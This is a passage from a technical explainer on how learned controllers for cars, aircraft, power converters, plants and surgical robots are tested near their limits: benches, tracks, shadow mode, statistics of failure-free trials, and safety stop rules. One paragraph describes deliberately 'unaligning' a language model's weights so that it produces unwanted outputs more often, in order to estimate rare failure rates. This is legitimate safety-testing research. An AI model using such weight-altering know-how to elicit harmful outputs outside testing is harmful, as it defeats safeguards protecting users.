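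The bench can simulate any extreme that its equations describe, including short circuits and dead sensors that would wreck a real machine, and the tester can repeat each one with exact timing. It cannot show an overheating component or a loose connector unless somebody has modelled them. The controller on the bench may also differ from the one that will go into service. *A Data-Driven Optimal Control Architecture for Grid-Connected Power Converters* (2025) describes a bench for testing converters, which connect equipment such as solar panels and batteries to the grid. The bench simulated the power circuit in steps of less than half a microsecond. The controller under test handled a voltage dip better than two conventional ones, but the engineers had left out its limits on inputs and outputs to make it run fast enough. The result therefore doesn't show how the controller would behave at those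 limits, which it might reach in a severe dip.

Much of the expense goes into making the parts work together. *An Improved Deep Reinforcement Learning Control Strategy for Traction Dual Rectifiers* (2026) describes a bench test of a learned controller for the power supply of trains. Mismatched software versions forced a redesign of the bench around an external processor.

Aircraft makers also build ground rigs, known as iron birds, that hold an aircraft's computers, hydraulics, landing gear and flight controls in roughly their final positions, without the fuselage. Actuators push against the controls in place of the air. Engineers can apply full loads, shut down a pump in the middle of a manoeuvre, and find faults that appear only when the systems run together. The air forces are simulated, so they are only as accurate as the equations driving the actuators.

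In the 1970s, a NASA team used an iron bird while preparing an F-8 jet to fly under computer control. The team had chosen the same IBM computer as the Space Shuttle, whose test bench stood in an air-conditioned laboratory at about 10 °C. The iron bird stood in a hangar without that cooling, where the computers overheated, and IBM had to change how it coated its circuit boards. The laboratory's cool air was in effect a modelled part of the environment, so a list of real and modelled parts should include the room's temperature.

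### Surrogate and scaled platforms

A surrogate lets a team test decision-making software in real motion before the final machine exists, or before anyone wants to risk it. The Department of Defense suggests progressing from simulated physics to small uncrewed aircraft such as the RQ-23A TigerShark, then to a converted fighter such as the X-62A, and finally to the intended aircraft. The software needs a common interface to move between them. Teams can send the cheapest surrogates where they would not risk an expensive prototype. But these surrogates cannot reveal weaknesses of the final airframe, and the department acknowledges in its guidebook that some results may not carry over if a surrogate differs too much from the final platform.

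A tester can calculate part of what carries over from a scaled car to a full-size one. Braking distance is v²/(2μg), where v is speed, μ the friction coefficient and g gravity. With μ = 0.9, a full-size car at 20 m/s stops in 22.7 metres and 2.3 seconds. A quarter-size car at 10 m/s stops in 5.7 metres, a quarter of the distance, so its braking distance is in proportion to its size. But it stops in 1.1 seconds, half the time. If the network needs 0.1 seconds to compute a command, that delay takes up twice the share of the small car's stopping time, as a 0.2-second delay would in the full-size car.

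The small car is therefore a harsher test of computing delay than the real one, so a pass is some evidence that the model can handle the delay in the real car. It is a poor test of anything that depends on air resistance or tyre behaviour under heavy load, because these don't scale in the same way.

### Closed tracks, with and without simulated traffic

On a closed track, testers can use the whole real machine and soak the surface, brake at the grip limit or send a dummy into the road. In a small campaign of this kind, *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (Luo, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested ReCogDrive, a network that turns camera images and a navigation command into a planned path, on a full-size Ford E-Transit van in an empty car park. A child-sized dummy stood on a wheeled board behind a parked vehicle, and someone pulled it into the van's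 path with a rope. Each of three versions of the network had five runs with the dummy and five control runs without it. A run counted as a safe passage if the safety driver didn't have to brake to avoid a collision.

The original network passed safely in one of five runs. A version with extra training on simulated scenes of hidden pedestrians passed safely in four, and a third version, which was also trained in a closed-loop driving simulation, did so in two. Five runs are too few to rank the versions with confidence, but the van's logs help to explain the results. When the dummy appeared, the original network was typically travelling at 3.98 m/s and was 1.9 seconds from the crossing point. The most successful version had already slowed to 2.87 m/s, which left 3.6 seconds. Luo and colleagues found that it had mainly learned to slow down near parked vehicles. Its braking after the dummy appeared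 was still limited, and no version brought the van to a full stop. In control runs without the dummy, its lowest speed was typically 3.91 m/s, so it wasn't driving slowly everywhere.

The test was fair in the sense used earlier, because a safe course of action existed. At 3.98 m/s, the original network had about 7.6 metres in which to stop the van. The van covered 3.2 metres in the roughly 0.8 seconds the network needed to compute a plan, and hard braking on dry asphalt would take about one metre more. The failures therefore came from the network and its delay, and would have been much harder to interpret if the van had been going too fast to stop. By the same calculation, the campaign provides no evidence about driving at the limit of grip. It also used a dummy pulled across by a rope, whereas a child might hesitate or turn back.

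Each physical run ties up a vehicle, a site and several people. *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025) collected practitioners' views and found that most still did their closed-loop testing in simulation because physical tests were expensive and complex.

Some teams reduce the danger by putting a real vehicle among simulated ones. *A Mixed-Reality Testbed for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) combines physical robot vehicles with scenarios from the CARLA simulator. *Multisource human-in-the-loop digital twin testbed for connected and autonomous vehicles* (2026) adds several human drivers, so that real and virtual vehicles respond to people as well as to one another. In these tests, a real car can brake hard for a simulated lorry that cuts in half a metre ahead, with no real lorry to hit if it fails to stop.

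When a real car is tested against a simulated lorry, the parts of the system being tested depend on where the lorry enters it. The camera network is not tested if software passes the lorry's position straight to the planner. Software can instead draw the lorry into the camera image, but the network then receives a picture without spray or glare unless somebody has modelled those too. Delays also introduce error. If the simulation receives the real car's position 50 milliseconds late, a car travelling at 20 m/s is a metre further on, which is twice the lorry's clearance.

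### Non-production plants and the 2025 industrial guidance

For a controller in a factory or waterworks, the equivalent of a closed track is a non-production plant, such as a pilot plant, a training rig or a line that is out of service. The pumps, valves and fluids are real, but a tester can close a valve against a running pump or feed the controller a false pressure reading without cutting off customers' water.

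The main weakness of a pilot plant is its small scale. A vessel one-tenth as wide and tall as the production vessel has ten times as much surface for each litre it holds, so it loses heat much more quickly. A reaction that would overheat in production may stay cool in the pilot plant, and a learned temperature controller will seem better than it is. The pilot plant also lacks the deposits that build up in production pipes over years, and the neighbouring units that draw on the same steam or power.

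*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* recommends an order for such tests on systems that control physical processes in critical infrastructure. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and partner agencies in the United States, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published it on 3 December 2025. It advises operators to begin on infrastructure built for testing, where low-fidelity tests allow quick changes. As the system matures, they can move to more realistic non-production systems, including hardware-in-the-loop. They should move the system into production for further tests only after sufficient testing outside production.

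CISA allows operators to speed up testing with virtualised controllers, which are software copies of industrial control computers, "when physical effects do not need modelling". A virtualised controller can show whether a model sends its commands in the right format, but not whether those commands will make a pump vibrate. CISA does not define "sufficient", so operators have to write their own acceptance criteria. It also asks them to keep production data from being exposed in test environments, which makes realistic tests harder to build because the most realistic inputs are recordings from the plant.

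*LC-Opt* (2025), which deals with learned controllers for liquid cooling in data centres, proposes a similar order. The controller would go from simulation to a physical testbed, then run in shadow mode in a real data centre, and then control a non-critical part of the cooling under supervision. The proposal also covers how a system should enter production without controlling all of it at once, which the agencies' advice leaves open.

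### Phantoms, animal tissue and live animals

Developers of surgical robots test their robots on phantoms, which are artificial models of body parts, and then on tissue from dead animals. Both give the robot something physical to grip, and testers can try bad camera angles and awkward starting positions without endangering a patient. However, neither bleeds or reacts as a living patient would.

A phantom can also hide differences between models. *SurgVIL* (2026) added surgical videos to the training data of three policies (trained models that choose a robot's actions) for a gallbladder task. The average success rate rose by 3.3% on a gallbladder phantom, but by 41.7% on real tissue and by 23.3% on tissue unlike the training specimens. A team that tested only on the phantom might have dropped the videos because they seemed to help so little.

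A test on real tissue can still miss failures if its pass criterion is too narrow. *Supervised Mixture-of-Experts for Surgical Grasping and Retraction* (2026) tested a policy trained on a phantom bowel in 15 trials on pig bowel, without further training. Three reviewers judged success from the final video frame, which had to show two graspers holding the tissue under enough tension. That frame can show a good grip even if the robot pinched or tore the bowel earlier in the trial.

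The number of specimens also limits how much the trials can show. In *EndoRSI* (2026), researchers steered an endoscope through six pig windpipes in two groups of three, with seven attempts per specimen under each test condition. That gave 84 attempts in the first group and 147 in the second, but they treated the specimens as the independent units. The 21 attempts per condition in each group are much stronger evidence about the three windpipes tested than about any other.

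In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested a policy for removing a rabbit's appendix in several of these environments. They first compared 31 designs in a simulator, with 16 runs of 15 seconds each. A run counted as a violation if an instrument strayed more than 10 millimetres from the trocar, the tube through which it enters the body. The design they chose completed the approach without a violation in 81% of runs and committed a violation in the rest.

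They then ran this design on two real robot arms, with a rabbit cadaver inside a training phantom. In 15 sessions with about 18 minutes of robot control, it committed no violations, and the largest deviation was 0.23 millimetres. A second network, meant to recognise the phase of the operation from the video, failed. It typically jumped to the final phase within 10.6 seconds, because the rig's images were unlike its training data. For the live operations, the team had a surgeon select the phase by pressing a key. As the rig test had indicated, the network was also unreliable on live animals, where its phase estimates agreed with the surgeon's only 24.6% of the time.

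The policy completed the operation in three of four live rabbits. Its largest deviation was 0.84 millimetres, and the stopping threshold was 5 millimetres. In the fourth rabbit, one arm was in a poor joint position when the surgeon handed over control, and a safety governor stopped it before the policy could act. The rig sessions had not exposed this handover problem. After those sessions, Yee and colleagues retrained the policy from scratch on 849 recordings from live rabbits and added control of an electrosurgical instrument, so the rig had tested the policy's design but not its final weights. Only the live operations tested whether the policy would switch on the instrument's current at the right moment.

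### Shadow mode

Shadow mode has the most realistic inputs of any test environment because it uses the live ones. It is a good way to find errors of perception and prediction. If the network predicts that a cyclist will be level with the car in two seconds, the tester can check the cyclist's position two seconds later. She can also discover that fog blinds the camera, or that a sensor in the real plant uses different units from the one on the test rig.

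As with stored data, we cannot tell from a log of the model's outputs where the model's actions would have led. A learned pump controller may propose running the pump too slowly all day, but the tank won't run dry because the existing controller still runs the pump and keeps the water level steady. Disagreements between the two controllers are also hard to score, since the new one may be right.

Luo and colleagues measured the difference on their van. They let each version drive, and they also had a rule-based program drive with the networks disengaged, then ran each network on the recorded camera images to get its plans. This second method gives a tester much the same information as shadow mode. The original network scored 0.781 out of 1 for avoiding collisions in its plans, yet it made only one safe passage in five when it drove. The results differ partly because the first rates individual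 plans and the second rates whole runs, which can fail because of a single bad plan. The program's driving probably also helped the network's score, because the program slows down before it reaches a parked vehicle, so the images came from a more careful approach than the network's own.

Tests on the recorded images identified the best version, which scored 0.989. They also gave a perfect score to another planner, LAW, whose plans covered only 2.3% of the expected progress when no pedestrian was present. In shadow mode, a model that would leave a car standing in the road can look very safe, because the car moves whatever the model plans. The log therefore needs to record progress as well as danger.

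Good behaviour in shadow mode offers the least reassurance about emergencies. *LaWanle* (2026) cites simulated versions of standard crash tests in which two driving planners, UniAD and VAD, collided in 89% and 93% of runs, although both perform well on recorded data.

Shadow mode also tests a model only under the extremes that happen to occur, and the tester cannot make them more severe. If a dangerous condition arises at random about once in 1,000 hours, one machine running in shadow mode for 30 days has about an even chance of encountering it. A hundred machines would encounter it about 72 times in total over the same period. The method therefore suits a large fleet much better than a single plant.

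When a controller is tested in shadow mode, its control decisions pose almost no risk, but a new connection to a live plant can slow down other software or give an attacker a way in. The *LC-Opt* proposal therefore overstates the case when it says that operators can use shadow mode to check a controller without any risk. CISA recommends that the plant push data out to the AI system instead of giving that system lasting access to the control network. This gives the tester live inputs without a return path for commands.

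### A worked choice for a power converter

Suppose a company has trained a neural network to control the converter between a battery and the local grid. The tester has found four hazards: a current surge during a voltage dip, a late or unstable response in the real electronics, overheating, and an oscillation in which this converter and its neighbours keep disturbing one another. She can hire a hardware-in-the-loop bench like the one with half-microsecond steps, or a power bench.

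*Grid-Connected, Data-Driven Inverter Control, Theory to Hardware* (2025) describes a suitable power bench with two real 3 kVA converters connected back to back. One acts as the grid and holds its voltage and frequency constant, while the other takes its commands from the controller under test. That controller ran 100 times a second on a microcontroller costing about $10, and separate hardware handled the fast switching.

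| Hazard | Hardware-in-the-loop bench | Power bench |
|---|---|---|
| Current surge in a voltage dip | Any depth, at any instant | Mild dips, if the grid-side converter can produce them |
| Late or unstable response | Computing delay, but only modelled noise | Yes |
| Overheating | Only as modelled | Yes, up to 3 kVA |
| Oscillation with neighbouring converters | Only with accurate models of them | No |

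She should start with the simulated power circuit, because any dip test on the power bench might destroy a transistor. A controller that runs 100 times a second may not issue a new command until 10 milliseconds after a dip begins, which is half a cycle of a 50 Hz supply. When the dip starts in the cycle could therefore matter as much as its depth. Testing five depths, five durations and twelve starting points takes 300 trials, or 50 minutes at ten seconds each.

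The power bench comes next, with the exact network and processor that will go into service. Engineers often shrink a network to make it fast enough, and a dip test on the original network would then test a different controller. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Free DRL Control for Power Inverters*, trained a large network to control an inverter (a converter that produces alternating current) and then trained a small one to copy it. Most of the data came from steady operation, so they gave extra weight to moments of rapid change, which the small network might otherwise have copied badly. The small network computed its commands in microseconds, and they tested it on kilowatt-level hardware.

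Neither bench tests for the oscillation. The simulated circuit could reproduce it only with accurate models of the neighbouring converters, including control software that their manufacturers may not share. On the power bench, the grid-side converter holds its voltage steady whatever the other converter does, so the voltage cannot swing in response. Shadow mode would not help, because the oscillation starts only when the trained model's commands reach the grid. The tester needs a small isolated grid with several manufacturers' converters on it. If she cannot get one, the first live connection should be at low power, behind a relay that disconnects the battery as soon as the voltage starts to swing.

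## Deciding how many trials are needed

If the power converter passes all 300 of its voltage-dip trials, a high failure rate is implausible. It could still fail occasionally, since a converter that fails on average once in 500 dips would pass 300 in a row more often than not. A short calculation gives the highest failure rate that remains plausible.

### Trials without a failure

Let p be the failure rate the tester wants to rule out. A controller that failed at that rate, independently in each trial, would pass n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. She wants this probability to be no more than α, the risk of error she is willing to accept. Taking logarithms gives

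n ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − p)

For 95% confidence, α is 0.05. To exclude a failure rate of 5%, the tester divides ln(0.05) = −2.996 by ln(0.95) = −0.0513, gets 58.4 and rounds up to 59 trials. For a small failure rate p, the number of trials is close to 3/p, so excluding a rate one-tenth as high takes about ten times as many trials. The table gives the number of trials needed at 95% confidence.

| Failure rate to exclude | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
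|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

At fifty track runs a day, 299 runs take six days and 2,995 take sixty.

The tester can also use the formula in reverse to find a lower bound on the success rate. After n successes and no failures, the 95% lower bound is 0.05 to the power 1/n. The J-turn study ended with only two runs on a real car. Two successes in two runs give a lower bound of √0.05, or about 22%. A car that failed in three-quarters of its runs would still succeed twice in a row about 6% of the time.

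### When a trial fails

To allow for one failure, the tester adds the probability of exactly one failure to the probability of none:

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ α

For the 5% claim, this gives 93 trials instead of 59. She has to choose between the two plans before she starts. If she plans 59 trials and extends to 93 only after seeing a failure, the controller gets two chances to pass. A controller with a true failure rate of exactly 5% would then pass 7.5% of the time, not 5%.

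A plan that allows no failures often rejects good controllers. A controller that fails in only 1% of trials has a 55% chance of completing 59 trials without a failure. Its chance of passing rises to 76% with 93 trials and one permitted failure, and to 87% with 124 trials and two. When trials are inexpensive, the longer plans are better. If a failure would kill a pedestrian in service, the tester may not want to permit any.

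The same method, applied to the trials with the child-sized dummy, gives a lower bound of 34% on the success rate for four safe passages in five and an upper bound of 66% for one in five, so the two ranges overlap widely.

### The Bayesian version

A confidence of 95% means that a controller with the excluded failure rate would produce a result this clean at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the controller is good enough. A Bayesian calculation gives that probability, but the tester must first state what she believed about the failure rate before the trials (the prior).

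A uniform prior treats every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After s successes and f failures, the success rate has a Beta(s + 1, f + 1) distribution. With 59 successes and no failures, the probability that the success rate is at least 95% is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or 95.4%. The two methods agree closely because the uniform prior has the same effect here as one extra success.

The prior matters more if the tester wants to use earlier evidence. If she counts 18 simulated successes as real ones, she needs 40 real trials instead of 58. But this assumes that a success in simulation is as strong evidence as a success on the track, which is one of the things the track trials are meant to test.

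In *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation*, Jiang and Yang (2026) built an approval rule on this calculation and tried it on simulated aircraft landings. They trained controllers by trial and error with two standard algorithms, PPO and SAC. They saved ten versions of the PPO controller, one after each million training steps, and two of the SAC controller, then ran up to 100 landings with each version. A landing counted as safe only if both legs made contact and the touchdown position, speed and pitch were all within limits.

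From the thirtieth landing onwards, the rule approved a controller if there was at least a 95% probability that its success rate was 95% or higher, and rejected it if that probability was 5% or less. Otherwise, testing continued. Four failures in the first 30 landings were enough for rejection.

The rule rejected nine of the twelve controllers, each within 32 landings. It took 274 landings to reject all nine, compared with 900 if each had run to the limit. Two controllers were still undecided after 100 landings. One of them, the last PPO version, had landed safely 95.7% of the time, so a simple 95% threshold would have approved it. By the Bayesian calculation, the probability that its true success rate was at least 95% was only 57%. The rule approved one SAC controller, which had a 99.0% success rate. (The paper says this happened after 74 landings. Under the stated rule, approval comes after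 58 landings without a failure or 92 with one, so 74 cannot be right.)

Checking the results after every landing reduces the number of trials but gives borderline controllers repeated chances to pass. Under this rule, a controller with a true success rate of exactly 95% would pass about 7.8% of the time. Jiang and Yang leave a large-scale check of such errors to later work.

They also warn that approval holds only for the conditions sampled, which in their study were particular ranges of starting height, speed, pitch, sensor noise and other disturbances. A controller approved under those conditions may do much worse in stronger winds. The simulation was also simplified and two-dimensional, so the results illustrate the rule but provide little evidence about whether any of these controllers could land a real aircraft.

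### Dependent trials

Sixty runs, ten a day for six days, are not independent if the results depend on the day's weather or on how someone calibrated the sensors that morning. A rough correction from survey statistics divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per day and ρ is the correlation between results from the same day. With ρ = 0.5, the sixty runs count as about eleven independent trials. Eleven trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above 24%, while sixty would rule out rates above 5%.

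More runs on the same day add little information. The tester learns more by spreading the runs over different days, vehicles and crews. In a simulator that gives identical results from identical settings, repeating a run adds no information.

### A model retrained midway

Suppose a network passes 39 trials and fails the fortieth, and the team retrains it. The retrained network then passes 20 trials. The tester cannot add the 39 earlier passes to these 20 to reach 59, because the earlier passes came from a different model.

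Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, pointed out that repairing ordinary software can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse the new fault may be. The only way they saw to gain confidence that this hadn't happened was to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure. The problem is greater for a trained network because retraining can change every parameter, while a programmer may change only three lines. In the landing study, one PPO controller's success rate fell from 94.1% to 87.2% after another million training steps, although some of the drop may be chance.

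After retraining, the trial count restarts at zero. Jiang and Yang counted only landings made after they froze the controller. The failed trial is still worth repeating to see whether the retraining worked, but if the team added it to the training data, passing it shows little about conditions the network hasn't seen.

### Pooling different conditions

If a tester runs 30 trials in each of ten conditions and sees six failures, the overall failure rate is 2%. If all six occurred in one condition, such as rain at dusk, the failure rate there is 20%. If the ten conditions were equally difficult, the chance of all six failures occurring in the same one would be about six in a million.

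The tester should be slower to react to two failures in one condition. If the true failure rate is 2% everywhere, there is a 72% chance that at least one of the ten conditions will show two or more failures. A few more trials in that condition will usually settle whether it is really worse.

The other nine conditions haven't been shown to be reliable either, because thirty trials without a failure exclude only failure rates above 9.5%. To exclude rates above 5% for each condition separately, she needs 59 failure-free trials per condition, or 590 in total, which would take about twelve days on the track.

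The pooled figure of 2% also doesn't predict the failure rate in service unless the ten conditions are equally common there. If the bad condition makes up 1% of service, the controller will fail 0.2% of the time overall. If it makes up 40%, the controller will fail 8% of the time. Tests at the edge of the envelope contain a much larger share of harsh conditions than service does, so their raw failure rate is usually a poor estimate of the service rate. The converter's 300 dips don't support a claim of less than 1% failures in service either, because the tester chose them on an even grid instead of drawing them at random from the dips the converter will meet.

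### Why testing cannot establish very low failure rates

For a machine that runs continuously, testers count hours of operation instead of trials. To show with 95% confidence that the hourly failure rate is below a given limit, they need about 3 divided by that limit in hours without a failure. Showing that a controller fails less than once in a million hours therefore takes three million failure-free hours, or 3.4 years with a hundred machines running day and night.

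Requirements for aircraft are much stricter. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also from 1993, Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed one chance in a billion of failing during a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this requirement would run for an average of ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce a single failure.

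The requirement makes sense because large fleets accumulate a lot of flying time. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that, at a rate of one catastrophic failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years.

If a system has run for t hours without a failure, and the tester had no earlier reason to trust it, it has only an even chance of running for another t hours without one. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 10,000 is 1,000/11,000, or 9%. The tester could start with a more favourable prior, but to believe in a median of a million hours to failure after 1,000 hours of testing, she would have to have believed it almost as firmly before the test.

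The two papers examine several ways to avoid this problem, and none works for a system of this kind. One is to repair each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli fitted such a trend to a program whose failure probability per input had fallen from 98% to 0.08% after a series of repairs. Even if the trend continued perfectly, the program would need 23 repairs to meet the aircraft requirement, and the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

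Testers can also run the tests faster than real time. This can work for software that receives one input a day, but a flight controller receives ten or more a second and already uses much of its computer's capacity, which leaves little room to speed up its tests. Tests of a car on a track have to run in real time.

A third is redundancy. If two controllers each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, they should fail together in only one hour in ten billion. But if they actually fail together once in ten million hours, testers could run them for 100 years and probably never see it. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 separately written versions of a program failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Two networks trained on the same data seem at least as likely to share weaknesses.

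The fourth is closest to extreme-condition testing. Engineers trust a bridge under normal traffic partly because it has carried much heavier loads. Littlewood and Strigini accept this reasoning when a design responds smoothly to an identifiable stress, but they found that software usually has neither a smooth response nor an identifiable stress. A learned controller for a physical machine is an intermediate case. Wind and low friction are real stresses, and a drone that copes with a gale will probably cope with a breeze. But the J-turn results in rain show that harsher conditions do not always make a test more difficult.

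Testing is still useful for more modest claims. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, with the caveat that it can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Some applications don't need that level. Littlewood and Strigini suggested that a moderately dependable surgical robot could reduce risk, because human surgeons also fail fairly often.

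### Importance sampling and deliberately hard traffic

Most miles of ordinary driving provide almost no information about crashes. A tester can use importance sampling, which means making dangerous situations more frequent by a known factor, counting the crashes, and correcting for that factor afterwards. If a situation x occurs with probability P(x) in ordinary traffic and Q(x) in the test, each crash in that situation counts as P(x)/Q(x) of a crash.

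In an invented example, another driver cuts in dangerously in one encounter out of 10,000, and the car under test crashes in 2% of those cases and in no others. Its true crash rate is therefore two per million encounters. To estimate that rate to within about 10%, the tester needs about 100 crashes, which would take 50 million ordinary encounters. If she makes the other driver cut in dangerously in half of the encounters, the car crashes once per 100 encounters and she needs only 10,000. To correct for the added cut-ins, she weights each crash by (1/10,000) ÷ (1/2) = 1/5,000. A hundred crashes in 10,000 encounters, multiplied by 1/5,000, again gives two per million.

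Feng, Yan and colleagues applied the idea to whole streams of simulated traffic in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (2021). Their background vehicles drive normally most of the time, but learn when to make a hostile manoeuvre and which one. Because these manoeuvres are rare and the tester knows their probabilities, the corrected crash rate remains unbiased.

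Two years later, the group put a real car among such vehicles. Michigan Engineering's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023) describes runs in virtual traffic at Mcity, an artificial town in Ann Arbor, and on a highway track in Ypsilanti. To train the virtual drivers, the researchers removed uneventful driving from their data and kept the dangerous moments, such as a driver running a red light. They reported that this reduced the test miles required by 99.99%. The reduction applies to failures provoked by other road users, but not to faults in the car itself, such as a worn tyre or a loose connector.

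Some of the same researchers have since proposed a test for independent assessors based on the method. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines the method with fixed scenarios that resemble a human driving test. Assessors use the fixed scenarios to check basic skills at several levels of risk, and the accelerated traffic to estimate the crash rate and look for unanticipated failures. Neither part requires access to the car's software. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) applies both to an open-source driving system.

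The corrected rate is accurate only if the tester's model of ordinary traffic is accurate. If dangerous cut-ins are twice as common as she assumed, the car's true crash rate is twice her estimate. Less obviously, the method can also misjudge failures in situations that the test makes less frequent. Suppose the invented car also crashes once in a million ordinary encounters, with nobody cutting in. Its true rate is then three per million. Of the tester's 10,000 encounters, 5,000 are ordinary, so she has about one chance in 200 of seeing such a crash. If she doesn't see one, she will typically report two per million, a third below the true rate. If she does, that single crash has a weight of 2 and raises her estimate to about 200 per million. The method is unbiased because these errors cancel out over many campaigns, but they can't cancel out in the single campaign she will run.

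These problems get worse as scenarios become more complicated. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* notes that importance sampling can become severely inefficient in complex traffic because the estimates vary so much. Crashes are also common in ordinary situations. Liu and colleagues kept the fixed scenarios partly because, in a study they cite, more than 90% of crashes involving autonomous vehicles happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. A tester who uses accelerated traffic should therefore reserve some trials for ordinary driving and report how much of the estimate depends on a few heavily weighted crashes.

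A language model's rare failures can come from its own randomness, since the same request may produce a different answer each time. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) alter a model's weights so that it produces the unwanted output more often, then correct their estimate for the change. They tested the method on models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, for events as rare as one in a billion. For events rarer than one in ten million, in the settings they could check best, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain repetition for the same computing effort. It requires access to the weights, so a company that rents a model through its maker's servers cannot use it.

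## Approaching the limits without causing harm

A tester who needs 59 failure-free runs near the grip limit also has to plan for the run in which the controller fails. She can keep the damage small by approaching the limit gradually, deciding beforehand when to stop, leaving a margin before real danger and keeping people at a distance. She can also let a person or separate software take over. Test teams normally combine these protections because none covers every case.

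### Build-up and stop rules

During build-up, the tester should compare the result of each step with a prediction as well as with the limit. Suppose a simulation predicts that a car will stray 0.2 metres from its path at 10 m/s, 0.3 metres at 14 m/s and 0.45 metres at 18 m/s, and the limit is one metre. On the track, the car strays 0.2 metres at 10 m/s, as predicted, but 0.6 metres at 14 m/s, twice the predicted distance. It is still within the limit, but the tester now has little reason to trust the prediction for 18 m/s and should find the cause of the discrepancy before going faster.

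Testers can also raise the consequences of a failure in stages. In the formation flight that Hobbs and colleagues analysed, the aircraft that the neural network would join could first be a computer model, then a simulator flown by a person, and finally a real aircraft. The network would receive position reports in all three cases, but a collision would be possible only in the last.

Testers may get no warning of a learned component's abrupt failures during build-up, so they need other safeguards as well. The Department of Defense warns against a "fly-fix-fly" approach, in which a team deals with safety failures only after they occur, and build-up can easily become this if the team doesn't make predictions.

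A stop rule specifies what ends a run and who may end it. It differs from an acceptance criterion because a run may have to stop for reasons unrelated to the model, such as a stranger walking onto the track. Teams should write the rules beforehand, since people who have waited all week for good weather will be tempted to finish the run. In the plan that Hobbs and colleagues studied, the ground station and the pilots of both aircraft could each stop the test. The aircraft would fly only by day and in good visibility, and any condition the plan hadn't foreseen would end the test.

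A stop rule also has to leave time to stop. If a car drifts sideways at 0.8 m/s and the safety driver needs 0.7 seconds to react, the car moves another 56 centimetres before he reacts. So if the rule is to take over at half a metre of drift, he cannot keep the car within one metre.

In *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025) developed an alert that warns a test pilot before the aircraft breaks a limit. They simulated a manoeuvre in which the pilot applies rudder one way for a second and then the other way, with a limit of 0.5 g on sideways acceleration (1 g is the acceleration of gravity). The aircraft's properties varied at random from run to run. The alert uses the latest three readings to predict the aircraft's state a quarter of a second ahead, then scores that state by its distance from states in earlier safe and unsafe runs. A low score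 means danger.

The pilot's team chooses ε, the share of unsafe runs that the alert may miss. With N recorded unsafe runs, the program sets the alert threshold at the kth lowest of their scores, where k is (N + 1)(1 − ε) rounded up. For 50 runs and a miss rate of 10%, k is 46. If the next unsafe run comes from the same population as the recorded ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the ranking, so the alert sounds in time with a probability of at least 46/51, or 90.2%. With 50 runs, the team cannot guarantee a miss rate below about 2%. Guaranteeing 1% requires 99 unsafe runs.

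In simulated tests, the miss rate stayed below the chosen level. The method gave fewer false alarms than all but one of the alternatives, a simpler alert based on predicted sideways acceleration. That alert needs a limit that can be written as a formula, whereas Feldman and colleagues designed their method for limits that can't. The work is a proof of concept, and its guarantee holds only if the real aircraft resembles the simulated ones. A quarter of a second is also barely enough time for a person to react.

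### Margins and distance

A restricted test envelope keeps the test inside the machine's true limits. The X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test experimental control software, has one built in. Its safety trips monitor quantities such as airspeed, the angle at which the wings meet the air, and how fast the control surfaces move. If any of these quantities leaves its restricted range, the aircraft disconnects the experimental software and returns ordinary F-16 controls to the pilot. The margin between the restricted envelope and the aircraft's true limits gives the pilot room to recover.

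The tester can also set an artificial limit at a safe distance from the real hazard. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested protection against flying too low by setting an artificial floor at 18,700 feet. An aircraft that sank through it would have failed the test without hitting anything. This makes the test somewhat less realistic, because the air is thinner at that height and an aircraft handles differently in it.

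Distance protects people even if all the software fails. If someone cuts the motors of a drone flying at 15 m/s, 50 metres above the ground, it falls for 3.2 seconds and lands up to 48 metres further on, ignoring air resistance. If the cut-off takes two seconds to act, the drone flies another 30 metres first, so spectators 60 metres away are too close. The calculation also assumes that the cut-off works and that the drone doesn't accelerate, so the tester should add a margin or use a net.

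Distance cannot protect a safety pilot on board. Hobbs and colleagues have a test engineer switch the network on and off while the safety pilot watches and stays ready to take control. The safety pilot also watches for hazards the software doesn't guard against, such as lingering in the other aircraft's wake. Hobbs and colleagues list ways this protection can fail, including distraction, overload and loss of consciousness under high acceleration. A pilot can also run out of time. At 1,200 miles per hour, the speed reported for some later X-62A encounters, an aircraft covers 2,000 feet in 1.1 seconds.

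### Run-time assurance

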